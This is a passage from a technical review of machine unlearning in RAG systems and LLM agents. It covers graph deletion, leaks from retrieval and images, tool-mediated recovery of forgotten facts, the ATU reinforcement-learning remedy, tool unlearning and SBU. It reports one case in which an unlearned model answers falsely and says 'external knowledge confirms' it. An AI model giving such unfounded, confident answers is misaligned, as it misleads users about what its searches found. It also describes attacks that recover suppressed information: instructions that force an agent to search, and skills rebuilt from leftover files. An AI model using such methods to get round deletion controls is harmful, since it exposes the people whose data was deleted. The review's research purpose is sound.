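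To delete a passage, Lightfoot removes its entries and recomputes the groups and links they affected. With $G(D)$ for the graph built from documents $D$, and any division of the documents into $A$ and $B$, the result is

$$\mathrm{delete}\big(G(A\cup B),\,B\big) = G(A)$$

This is the graph equivalent of exact unlearning. It holds because each link depends only on the two names it joins, so neither the order of insertion nor any deleted passage can affect what remains. Even an ordinary rule such as "link each name to its two nearest neighbours" would break this property. If a name's nearest neighbours are B, C and D, in that order, the graph stores links to B and C. Deleting B leaves only the link to C, but a graph rebuilt without B would link the name to both C and D.

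Allu deleted 1,140 of 11,402 passages from three systems and compared two of them with a fresh graph of the surviving passages:

| System | Time | Model calls | Matches a fresh graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightfoot | 14 seconds | 0 | Yes |
| HippoRAG 2 | 9 seconds | 0 | Yes, apart from rounding |
| LightRAG | 3.7 hours | 2,187 | Not tested |

HippoRAG 2 limits each name to its 100 nearest neighbours, but no name in this collection had that many. The limit did take effect in a small artificial collection full of nearly identical account names, where HippoRAG 2 had 7,558 synonym links after a deletion, compared with 8,123 in a fresh graph. Lightfoot matched its fresh graph in that collection too. An earlier version of Lightfoot had failed the same kind of check by 12 entities and 340 links, so the comparison can catch real errors.

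Lightfoot supports exact deletion, yet indexing the large collection with it cost $1.64 in model calls, compared with $2.23 for HippoRAG 2 and about $9.50 for LightRAG. Its answers were about as accurate as HippoRAG 2's. However, it lacks the community reports that help with questions about a whole collection, and Allu didn't test such questions. The number of links can also grow with the square of the number of similar names if there is no limit on neighbours.

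Deletion can also be exact when the graph itself is wrong. In the artificial collection, the 0.92 rule merged 201 of 240 names into groups that mixed different accounts or orders, and deletion preserved these mistakes. An optional rule against linking names that contain different numbers fixed this. The comparison also covers only the contents that the database reports, so it wouldn't reveal old data in the files like that found by Chakraborttii and colleagues.

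### Answers that come back from other entries

Even after a clean deletion, a system may still give the right answer, either because the model has the fact stored in its weights or because the search found it elsewhere. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) separates these two causes in a small model with 382 million parameters, trained to look facts up in a database and store as few as possible in its weights.

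The database holds entries such as "United States – capital – Washington, D.C." For each fact $f$ with answer $o$, the researchers asked the same question in three conditions: with the full database, after deleting the fact and its known aliases, and after the same deletion with retrieval switched off. With $Y_{\text{on}}$ and $Y_{\text{off}}$ for the model's answers in the last two conditions, they define

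$$L(f) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{off}} = o], \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{on}} = o \text{ and } Y_{\text{off}} \neq o]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $L$ counts answers that remain in the weights, and $R$ counts those that return through retrieval. Without retrieval, the model gave the deleted answer in about 13 of 12,228 tests (0.11%).

With retrieval on, the results depended on what else the database held. The researchers used the model's released database of 54.6 million entries and built small ones to make deletion harder:

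| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Released database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Differently worded entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the last row, the model kept about two fifths of its original accuracy. After the researchers deleted the entry on the US capital, for example, the search still found "Government of United States – seat of government – Washington, D.C." The deletion had missed this entry because it isn't an alias of the deleted one. When no entry is similar enough to the question, the software also returns the closest one anyway, which gives the model more chances to find the answer by accident.

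The very low figure for the weights probably doesn't apply to ordinary RAG systems, whose language models learned many facts in training. It may also understate how much this model's weights store, because the researchers' settings favor lookup, and lookup returns "unknown" when retrieval is off. The researchers also didn't test whether further training could recover facts, as it has recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge in other models.

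Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry whose embedding is close to the target's, but haven't tested it. This could delete too much, because in Ohrimenko's experiments with conversation memory, a similarity threshold loose enough to catch the facts meant for deletion also removed most of the others.

### Deleting stored images

An index can also hold photographs, and a photograph can reveal a fact that nobody wrote down. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MemLeak*, tested this on 300 facts about 38 invented people, using generated pictures tagged with the facts they illustrate. They deleted the text of each fact, then asked a multimodal model about it while showing it some of the person's stored pictures:

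| Also deleted | Facts recovered from the pictures |
|---|---|
| No pictures | 48.7% |
| Pictures tagged with the fact | 12.0% |
| Those, plus others that a model judged related | 2.0% |

The model recovered none of the facts without pictures and one with a stranger's pictures. One user had deleted a preference for diving in warm tropical waters, but the model inferred it from the remaining pictures, which included a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline. Nearly half of the facts that leaked through pictures couldn't be recovered from the person's remaining text, so a text-only check would have missed them.

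The last step in the table removed 21% of the pictures that would otherwise have stayed, so someone who deletes several facts this way could lose much of an album. Whether the 12% should count as a failure depends on the request. Wang and Zhang count it as a failure whenever a model can work out the fact from the same user's data, but a user who wants one caption gone may be happy to keep the holiday pictures.

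Image embeddings can also remain after deletion. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 158 face photographs from a ChromaDB index, then read their embeddings from the files. They matched 99% of the embeddings to the right person by comparing them with other photographs of the same people that were still in the index. This method would not identify a person whose only photograph had been deleted, unless the attacker had another picture. Neither study tested screenshots of documents, which contain readable text as well as an image.

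### Knowledge supplied again in the prompt

Retrieval also causes the opposite problem when a document supplies a fact that unlearning removed from the model's weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning therefore fails as a way to control what a model can do.

Their illustration uses animals. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose that the developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it still knows cats. A user can write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the forbidden material, then with a suitable prompt

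$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X)$$

A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would only produce a model that never saw the material, and that model could still learn it from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect the filters to be imperfect too. The paper makes a conceptual argument without experiments, so it doesn't show how much help a user would have to supply for a hard task. The argument is stronger when the user supplies only a definition and the model works out the rest, or when an index supplies material the user has never seen. It is weaker when the user pastes in a complete recipe, because that user already has the information.

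Unlearning can still succeed as data deletion if the model answers from a newsletter pasted into its prompt, because a model never trained on the data could do the same. Shumailov and colleagues accept this and exclude privacy requests from their claim. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats this ability as worth protecting. Its experiments show that leading unlearning methods often stop a model from using a removed fact even when the prompt states the answer. Versions of these methods trained to preserve the ability removed the targeted facts about as well as the originals.

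The correct result of a test that puts forgotten content in the model's prompt can therefore depend on why the content was removed. After an erasure request, or an author's objection to training on a book, the model should still read what a user gives it, and the operator needs to delete any copy in its index separately. For instructions on building a weapon, the system should not help, wherever the instructions came from, so a model that has forgotten them but will follow them from a retrieved document fails the test.

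### Retrieval as a way to simulate forgetting

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, use retrieval to suppress a model's knowledge. To make a model appear to forget Harry Potter, they add entries to the retrieval index without changing the model's weights. Each entry contains a description of the topic, so that the search will find the entry, and an instruction forbidding the model to write about the topic. When a user asks about Hogwarts, the system adds the entry to the prompt and the model refuses to answer.

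The researchers tested 100 topics with five questions each, using GPT-4o both to search the index and to judge the results. The method succeeded on more than 99% of questions with GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-2-7b-chat. Gradient ascent succeeded on 35.9% with Llama, but it had only five training examples per topic. Adding five topics to the index took about a minute, and the method works on commercial models whose weights the operator can't change. With an ordinary search component in place of GPT-4o, success fell to 95.3%, and to 93.6% in an agent. Prompts designed to break the rules lowered it further on GPT-4o, though it stayed above 87%. The researchers also showed that the image generator DALL·E 3 left tomatoes out of its pictures, but gave only a few examples.

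Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the model's weights. Anyone who bypasses the index can still ask for it, and so can a user whose question doesn't trigger the right entry. Wang and colleagues also report that a membership inference test performed close to chance, but since the weights haven't changed, this result can't mean that the training data has lost its influence on them.

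When the method hides a specific private record, it also stores the information again. The entry contains the record's full text, so that the search can match it to questions about the record, followed by an instruction to keep it secret. In the paper's example, the entry gives an invented woman's street address and email. To hide where Ruth Pellow lives, the operator would have to write her address into the index and keep it there, because deleting the entry would let the model answer again.

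## Tools that bring back what the weights have lost

Suppose that unlearning has removed Ruth Pellow's home town from a model's weights, and that the agent's memory and document index don't contain it either. When a user asks where she lives, the model lacks the answer, so it searches the web, finds the newspaper's report on the Skerrow flower show and answers "Skerrow". *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this *tool-mediated recovery*.

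### How much comes back

Chen and colleagues made models unlearn 100 of the famous people in RWKU and the Harry Potter novels in MUSE. They tested each model alone and then as an agent with web search, Wikipedia search and a local database, which for MUSE contained passages from the novels. The scores below measure how much of the correct answers the models gave to questions about the forgotten material, so lower is better.

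| Benchmark and model | Original, alone | Original, with tools | After NPO, alone | After NPO, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| RWKU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 |
| RWKU, Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 |

In all three RWKU rows, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. For Qwen3-8B, NPO halved the score when the model answered alone but made almost no difference once it had tools. Gradient ascent, DPO and refusal training had the same weakness on Qwen3-4B, where tools raised the scores by 15 to 25 points.

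Tools also supply facts that the original model never knew, so some of this rise isn't recovery. For example, the original Qwen3-4B named Robert Bloch as the author of *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories* and correctly answered H. P. Lovecraft only after searching. The fairer comparison is therefore between the unlearned agent's 68.6 and the original agent's 74.6.

An agent's prompt and format might also draw out knowledge that is still in the weights. In one example, the unlearned model searched for Stephen King's birthplace, found nothing useful and answered "Portland, Maine" from what it called general knowledge. To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues ran the same agent with its tools switched off. It scored 45.8 and the model alone scored 44.6, so tool access accounts for nearly all of the rise to 68.6.

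Unlearning also generally made the agents use tools more often on questions about the forgotten material. After NPO, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 76.6% of these questions. The test prompt includes an instruction to use tools when unsure, so an agent that searches for an answer it has lost is following that instruction.

Better unlearning wouldn't stop tools from bringing information back. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put invented personal details in a database or a text index and gave Llama-3.1-8B tools to search them. The details had never been in the model's weights, so the model was in effect a never-exposed reference. Tests of the weights found nothing, but the agent's final answer revealed the detail for 83.2% of questions with the database and 20.3% with the text index. The detail appeared in the final answer or elsewhere in the agent's working record, including tool results,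 for 85.5% of questions with the database and 60.2% with the text index.

Tool access can also lower scores. On a benchmark of invented authors, Lin and colleagues found that it lowered scores on the forgotten authors but also made answers about the others substantially worse.

### Training on whole trajectories

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Agentic Tool Unlearning (ATU), for companies that release a model but can't control which tools other developers connect to it. The first stage is ordinary parametric unlearning with a method such as NPO. The second stage puts the model in simulated agents with search tools and trains it by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher reward more likely.

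The reward applies to a whole *trajectory*, meaning the question, every tool call and result, and the final reply. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the trajectory and assigns one of these values:

| Reward | Question about the forgotten target | Question the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | Refuses or gives no information | Correct and helpful, with suitable tool use |
| +0.5 | – | Partly correct, or a small formatting fault |
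| +0.3 | Ambiguous, with no clear leak | – |
| 0 | – | Unclear |
| −0.5 | Searches for the target but exposes no answer | Wrong, unsupported, or uses an irrelevant tool |
| −1.0 | Information about the target appears in the trajectory | Refuses needlessly or invents a good deal |
| −2.0 | The final reply reveals the answer | – |

The questions the model should answer include ones about related people and 80 tasks for unrelated tools, such as a calendar and a hash calculator. Without these, the model could earn high rewards by refusing every question or never using a tool.

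For each question, the model produces a group of four trajectories. The training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in its group to get an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose that the question is where Stephen King was born and that the four rewards are +1, −0.5, −1 and −2. Their mean is −0.625 and their standard deviation is about 1.083, which gives these advantages:

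| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Says it doesn't know | +1.0 | 1.50 |
| Searches, finds nothing and gives no answer | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| Search returns "Portland, Maine", but the reply withholds it | −1.0 | −0.35 |
| Replies "Portland, Maine" | −2.0 | −1.27 |

Training makes the first trajectory much more likely and the last much less likely. It also makes the second slightly more likely, despite its negative reward, because that reward is above the group's average. In a group of two refusals and two such searches, each search would have an advantage of −1.

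If all four trajectories reveal the answer, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. So for RWKU, Chen and colleagues tried to include at least two safe replies, such as "I do not know", and at least two trajectories without tools in each group.

The full loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon_c,\,1+\epsilon_c)\,A_i\big)\Big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_1\big)$$

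where $\rho_i$ is the trajectory's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Clipping this ratio limits how much the model gains from a large change in one step. If $\epsilon_c$ were 0.2, making the first trajectory more than 1.2 times as likely would bring no further benefit. The last term penalises the model for drifting from $\pi_1$, the model at the end of the first stage. This helps it keep its general abilities and stops it from relearning what the first stage removed.

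### What the training achieves and costs

With tools available, the second stage lowered the NPO model's RWKU score from 68.6 to 47.5 and its MUSE score from 29.8 to 15.8. These are close to the first-stage model's scores without tools, 44.6 and 9.7. The larger models' RWKU scores fell to 41.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 33.8 for Qwen3-8B.

The RWKU average hides a large gap on direct questions. These are the scores for each type of question on Qwen3-4B:

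| Question type | Original, alone | After NPO, alone | After NPO, with tools | After both stages, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 45.7 | 26.5 | 48.2 | 12.5 |
| Direct question | 55.2 | 27.5 | 78.3 | 58.3 |
| Adversarial prompt | 60.9 | 54.8 | 69.9 | 52.7 |

After both stages, the agent still reveals slightly more in answer to direct questions than the original model did without tools. Direct questions are also the kind ordinary users are most likely to ask.

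The training also reduced performance elsewhere. With tools, the score on related facts that the model should keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8, although on Qwen3-8B it rose from 80.7 to 85.7. On 40 tasks with unfamiliar types of tool, such as airline booking, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, a difference of two tasks. The second stage took 1.97 hours on a server with four RTX 4090 GPUs, in addition to 0.82 hours for NPO. A simpler second stage that trained the model on fixed refusals took 1.10 hours and kept more of the related facts (58.8), but it lowered the forget score only to 59.9.

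Some of the new replies are false. After both stages, the model searched for who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, didn't find the answer and named Ramsey Campbell, adding that "external knowledge confirms" this. In another example, the model completed "King of ___" for Stephen King with "abilia" instead of "Horror". The reward table has no specific penalty for false replies to questions about the forgotten target, so this training does little to discourage them. A user may trust such a reply more because the agent appears to have looked it up.

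The choice of judge also had a large effect. Training with Qwen3-8B as the judge lowered the forget score only to 60.0. Chen and colleagues compared their chosen judge with two people who scored 72 trajectories. It gave exactly the same score as the people in 63.9% of cases and agreed on whether the reward should be positive, negative or zero in 83.3%. Both figures were higher than for the other two judges tested, but the chosen judge would still give many trajectories the wrong reward.

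### Other tools, no tools and orders to search

Chen and colleagues checked whether the model had only learned to avoid the particular tools used in training. They replaced several search tools with similar ones, such as DuckDuckGo with Tavily, without retraining. The NPO agent scored 64.0 and the ATU agent 46.7, so the effect carried over to the new tools.

The ATU agent scored 45.1 without tools, and tools added only 2.4 points, compared with 22.8 before the second stage. The second stage therefore removed most of the benefit of searching but hardly changed what the model could recall without tools. Most of the remaining score comes from knowledge that NPO failed to remove. The agent still called a tool on 63.6% of the forget questions, so much of the change must be in what it searches for and what it does with the results.

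In the hardest test, an added instruction forced the agent to search, which raised tool use to 100% for both models:

| Added instruction | NPO agent | ATU agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Search before answering | 89.9 | 59.6 |
| Treat the search as a required audit step | 78.7 | 44.3 |
| Name the target in the search | 80.6 | 50.6 |
| Copy the tool's output exactly | 71.1 | 57.7 |
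| Return the search result word for word | 62.2 | 40.6 |

The ATU agent always revealed less than the NPO agent, but an attack as simple as telling it to search first raised its score by 12.1 points.

The main results may also depend partly on the questions being familiar from training. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained the second stage on 28 questions about Stephen King and tested it on 19 others. The score fell from 52.6 to 36.8, which matches a drop from ten correct answers to seven. A difference of three answers about one person is little evidence that the training carries over to new questions.

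### Whether repeating a public page is a failure

A reference model that was never exposed to the information about Ruth Pellow would run the same search, so an agent that finds her town in the newspaper is behaving correctly by that standard. ATU trains the model to behave differently from that reference, which in Bogen and colleagues' terms adds suppression to an attempt at removal. Most of the test questions also ask for information that is a poor candidate for suppression. For example, hiding Stephen King's birthplace protects nobody because it is on his Wikipedia page.

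Chen and colleagues reply that they are concerned with cases where the model must not disclose the target at all and its developer can't ensure that later tools will follow the same rule. They don't regard every retrieved answer with a named source as a failure. Their example is a company that removes memorised text from copyrighted books before releasing a model, which another developer then connects to a search tool. Even if the model names the source, its reply still contains the copyrighted text.

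This is a good answer where such a rule exists, but an erasure request doesn't automatically create one. If Ruth Pellow asks a developer to remove her photograph from its training data, the newspaper can still publish its report and users can still read it. Lin and colleagues want an unlearned agent to keep its ability to retrieve public information, and they judge recovery only within stated limits on what the agent may access.

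ATU is also poorly suited to the adversary Chen and colleagues describe, a developer who chooses the agent's prompts and tools in order to recover the target. That developer can read the search results directly, so training the model to withhold them does not keep them secret. ATU makes more sense when the developer has connected a search tool without considering the restriction, and the people asking questions see only the agent's replies.

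### Controlling access at the tool

An operator who wants to withhold the information can place a filter between the model and its search tool. The filter could reject searches for Ruth Pellow's address and remove passages about it from other results before they reach the model. It would work with any model, and the operator could change it without retraining. The model could also truthfully answer that it found nothing, instead of inventing a different town.

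Such a filter has to check results as well as queries. A user might ask who won the dahlia prize at the Skerrow flower show, without mentioning Ruth Pellow, and receive a page that names her and her street. The operator also has to keep a list of what to hide, like the one LUMoE's router needs. If the list is too broad, the filter will block useful pages about other people with the same name. Chen and colleagues suggest combining ATU with access controls, filters on retrieved text and monitors that detect suspicious searches, but they haven't tested any of these.

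Yu and colleagues also tested interventions at other points in the agent, including a filter that removed protected details from the model's reasoning. When the agent had access to the database, the filter cut the share of final answers that revealed the detail from 83.2% to 46.3%. The detail still appeared somewhere in the agent's record for 85.7% of questions, because the lookup tool had already returned it. It therefore leaks if users or other programs can see the tool results or the logs.

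A second method acted earlier, replacing the person's name with noise before the model read the question. It stopped every leak from the database and reduced leaks from the text index to 0.5% of questions. But its effect on the agent's ability to do its task depended on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the agent failed to complete its task properly on 73% of the database questions about protected people, up from 9%. With Mistral-7B, the failure rate rose only from 4% to 5%.

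### Making a model forget a tool

A developer may instead want the model to forget how to use a tool, perhaps because the tool has a security flaw, breaks a privacy rule or no longer exists. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) introduced this task for models that learn tools through fine-tuning, which stores the ability to call each tool in the weights. Unlike ATU, which keeps the search tool in use and tries to suppress certain facts, the paper's method, ToolDelete, tries to remove the ability to use a tool without affecting the model's factual knowledge.

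Telling such a model in its prompt not to use the tool isn't enough, because the knowledge remains in the weights and another prompt may bring it out. Let $f_0$ be the model before it learned any tools, $f$ the model afterwards and $f'$ the unlearned model. If $g(f,t)$ measures how much model $f$ knows about tool $t$, ToolDelete aims for

$$g(f',t) \le g(f_0,t) \quad \text{for tools to forget}$$

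$$g(f',t) \approx g(f,t) \quad \text{for tools to keep}$$

on average over each group of tools. Its third aim is for $f'$ to keep the general abilities of $f_0$, such as writing text and code.

To meet the first aim, Cheng and Amiri give $f_0$ the requests that used to call the forgotten tools and use its replies as the new training targets. For a forgotten weather tool, the model would learn to answer a request for tomorrow's forecast as it did before it was trained to use the tool. For the tools to keep, training continues on the original tool calls. One version of ToolDelete uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other uses DPO to train the model to produce the desired reply rather than the undesired one. To protect general abilities, the method also adjusts the weights in a direction associated with those abilities, calculated by subtracting one model's weights from another's.

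ToolDelete lowered performance on the forgotten tools from 75.7 to 30.5 with SFT and to 28.7 with DPO. A model retrained without those tools scored 38.5, perhaps because practice with other tools helps a model use an unfamiliar one. ToolDelete scored lower because its target is a model that never learned any tools. The extra loss does little harm when the tool has a security flaw, but it leaves the model 8 to 10 points too low if the goal is to match a model retrained without the tool.

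Cheng and Amiri also developed LiRA-Tool, a membership inference test to detect signs that a model was trained on a particular tool. ToolDelete took 74.8% less training time than retraining. The evidence for other models is less complete because the paper's results table for one model, Gorilla, is identical to another table.

Removing a tool from the weights doesn't remove its instructions from the rest of the agent. A model that has forgotten the weather tool could learn it again from documentation in its prompt. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose operators had withdrawn a skill by deleting its entry from the list of available skills. In all 88 simulated attacks, the skill could be rebuilt from leftovers such as old files, transcripts, memory entries and descriptions of how to call it. Clearing those leftovers and blocking suspicious attempts to save or run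 the rebuilt skill cut successful attacks to ten.

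## Unlearning across weights, memory and tools at once

An operator can remove a fact from one component of an agent and later find it there again, because the components pass text to one another. Xu and colleagues use the term *split forgetting* for when a fact has been removed from one component but another can still reveal it.

### Backflow in both directions

Suppose the operator deletes every record about Ruth Pellow from the neighbour's agent but leaves the model as it was. A week later, the neighbour asks where to send a birthday card. The model recalls the town, Skerrow, from the captioned photograph in its training data, and the software saves the exchange, which puts the town back in the agent's memory. The new record has no link to the deleted ones, so the operator can't use provenance to connect it to the earlier deletion request.

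The evening summary in memory can also put Skerrow back in the prompt after the developer has removed it from the weights. The weights stay clean unless someone later trains the model on stored conversations. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes a system that does this training every night. A language model extracts facts from recent conversations and writes short practice conversations about each one, and the system trains a LoRA adapter on them. This preserved 80.4% of the knowledge tested, compared with 36.8% after three rounds of compressing the conversation into summaries. A system that retains facts more reliably would also be more likely to put Skerrow back into the weights, and deleting the summary the next morning would not remove it from them.

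*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by keeping personal data out of shared weights. Each user has a separate proxy, which the operator can delete without retraining anything. This would stop the neighbour's conversations from mixing with those of other users. It wouldn't help with the photograph, which was in the training data before the neighbour used the agent.

Some of the clearest measurements of how stored text affects later behaviour concern hostility instead of facts. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated online discussions that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile. Each later agent read a running summary and the message before its own. A toxicity classifier rated every summary as safe, but the later agents' messages had an average toxicity score, on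 a scale of 0 to 1, of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one. Rewriting the summaries reduced this gap from 0.140 to 0.086. Cleaning each message before it entered the transcript or the summary reduced the gap to less than 0.001.

Part of that advantage arose because early cleaning also kept the next agent from reading the hostile message itself. But the gap was still 0.097 when agents saw only the summary, so the summaries carried some of the hostility. Changing the weights alone wasn't enough either. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, a hostile start raised the later agents' average toxicity by 0.130. Training the model to prefer neutral replies reduced the rise to 0.061, and adding controls on the transcript and summaries reduced it to 0.006. The effects may differ in size for facts, because a town's name is easier to find and delete than a hostile tone.

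### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, combine memory deletion and weight training in one method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU). The memory is a graph that links each stored message to the summaries, reflections and knowledge-graph entries derived from it. Reflections are notes that the agent writes about its earlier conversations. A request to forget sets off these steps:

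1. SBU adds the identifiers of the target messages to a blocklist. Each search fetches two to three times as many candidates as it needs and drops the blocked ones.
2. It follows the graph from the target messages to everything derived from them.
3. It marks reflections as outdated, lowers a reference count on each shared item, and removes items whose count reaches zero.
4. It deletes the target messages and their embeddings.
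5. It rebuilds the vector index once the blocklist has more than 100 entries.
6. It trains the weights to give uninformative answers to questions about the target.

The paper's formal definition of deletion is stricter than steps 2 and 3. With $D_F$ for the messages to forget, and $S$, $R$ and $K$ for the summaries, reflections and graph entries, it defines

$$\mathrm{Dep}(D_F) = \{v \in S \cup R \cup K : \text{some } m \in D_F \text{ leads to } v\}$$

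and requires the system to remove all of $\mathrm{Dep}(D_F)$. Suppose the neighbour's evening summary draws on the message about Ruth Pellow and on another about a dentist's appointment. Under the definition, the summary has to go. Under the procedure, its reference count falls from two to one and it stays, with Skerrow still in the text. Keeping it is safe only if the system also rewrites it, and the published algorithm doesn't list that step. Counting sources works better in Stashbird, where each item is a single relation that another conversation can fully support.

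The blocklist has a gap too, because it holds the identifiers of deleted records but not their content, so it can't block a new record that mentions Skerrow. If the model can still produce facts about the town from its weights, its answer to a question can put them back in memory. SBU relies on its last step, training the weights, to prevent this.

### Training toward random answers

For the weights, SBU compares the model with a copy of the network that has random weights and has never learned anything. With $F$ and $R$ now standing for the forget and retain sets used in training, the loss is

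$$L(R,w) + \lambda T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{random}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on retained examples. The second pulls the model's predictions for forgotten questions toward those of the random network, which spreads probability widely over the possible tokens. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this pull, and the temperature $T$ flattens both sets of predictions before the comparison.

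For example, a model choosing among four towns might give the right answer, Skerrow, a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each. If the random network gives each town 0.25 and $T$ is 1, the divergence is 0.80. It falls to zero when the model also gives each town 0.25. If training pushes Skerrow down to 0.01 and the others up to 0.33, the divergence rises to 0.24. Gradient ascent would reward this last change, but SBU penalises it because a model that avoids the right answer is no longer uncertain.

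A random network is still a poor stand-in for a never-exposed model, which would reply in fluent English, whereas a model that fully matched the random network would produce gibberish. In practice, the result depends on how far the training goes. Wang and colleagues tried 34 settings on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. With $\lambda$ below 0.5, the model still answered 86% of the forgotten questions correctly. With $\lambda$ at 3 or more, accuracy fell to 64% on the forgotten questions, but also to 66% on unseen ones. The best setting, with $\lambda$ at 1.5, gave 68% on the forgotten questions and 90% on unseen ones.

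### Why memory comes first

SBU cleans the memory before it trains the weights so that the training prompts don't contain the target. If a search still returned the summary that mentions Skerrow, ordinary training on a retained question could reinforce what the model knows about the town. When training on a forgotten question, the prompt would contain the answer, so the model might learn to ignore what it reads while the fact stayed in its weights.

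With this order, the weights still hold the fact after the memory is cleaned, so an agent that kept talking to its user before training ended could save the town again. The algorithm repeats both stages several times, but each pass searches for the same identifiers, so it would miss the new record. An operator could stop the agent from saving memories until training ends, or search the memory again afterwards. The paper's experiments don't include the reverse order, so the case for cleaning memory first rests on the reasoning and on indirect evidence such as the toxicity experiments.

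### Results on medical exam questions

The agent in the main experiment used II-Medical-8B, a medical model built on Qwen3-8B, and retrieved five of its 2,000 stored memories for each question. Wang and colleagues asked it to forget 100 questions from MedQA, a set of professional medical exam questions. The last column gives the AUC of a membership inference attack, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Forgotten questions | Unseen questions | Attack AUC |
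|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.0% | 87.0% | 0.618 |
| NPO | 90.0% | 87.7% | 0.637 |
| SBU, weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| SBU, memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| SBU, both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

The complete method did best on all three measures, but training the weights produced almost all of the drop in accuracy on forgotten questions. Cleaning the memory as well lowered that accuracy by another 1.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. It had a clearer effect on the attack, lowering its AUC from 0.583 to 0.552.

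Wang and colleagues say that the other methods did badly because they left the memory unchanged, so private information could still leak through retrieval. But the weights-only version of SBU also left the memory unchanged and still reached 74.3%. Its loss function or settings therefore more likely explain its lead over gradient ascent and NPO, neither of which had any real effect on the forgotten questions. The paper's headline 24.8% improvement in privacy also relies on a weak baseline, a LoRA-based method that scored slightly worse than no unlearning at all. The improvement over gradient ascent, the strongest alternative in this test, is 17%.

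The effect was larger in a separate test of the memory. Accuracy on the forgotten MedQA questions fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on retained questions rose from 54% to 56%. In a short simulated session, searches found the target records every time before deletion and never afterwards. Xu and colleagues note that the agent could stop retrieving the records and still answer 73% of the forgotten questions, so the retrieval and question-answering results support different conclusions. They regard SBU as a controlled prototype.

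### Whether 73% means failure

An agent that answers about 73% of forgotten medical exam questions correctly could be doing no better than one that never saw them, because someone new to an exam question can work out the answer from general medical knowledge. II-Medical-8B without any memory answers 78.4% of MedQA questions correctly. On MedMCQA, an agent whose memory contained only retained records answered 72.0% of the forgotten questions correctly. A score near zero would suggest damage. If the target were Ruth Pellow's address, however, an agent that still gave it 73% of the time would have failed to forget it.

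The scores on unseen questions suggest the opposite. If the forgotten questions are a random sample of the exam, a never-exposed agent should do about as well on them as on other unseen questions. SBU's agent got 92.5% of the unseen questions right, so by that comparison it is almost 20 points too weak on the forgotten ones. The original agent also did slightly worse on the questions it was supposed to forget than on unseen ones, so it had no visible advantage for unlearning to remove. Khan and colleagues' first check is designed to catch this problem.

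The forgotten questions may be harder, or the memory may contain records that help with the unseen ones. The agent with only retained memories showed the same pattern, scoring 72.0% on forgotten questions and 89.7% on unseen ones. But it still had its original weights, so it isn't a complete reference. Finding the right score would require an agent whose weights and memory were both rebuilt without the 100 questions.

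Wang and colleagues compare SBU with the agent whose memory they rebuilt and report that the two match closely, but the comparison uses runs with forget sets of different sizes. The table's heading gives the size as 100 questions, while the SBU row repeats the exact results of an earlier experiment with 1,000. The row also mislabels two of those results, giving accuracy on unseen questions (89.33%) as accuracy on retained questions, and accuracy on other benchmarks (89.00%) as accuracy on unseen questions. Elsewhere, the paper reports different results for a forget set of 100, including 92.33% accuracy on unseen questions.

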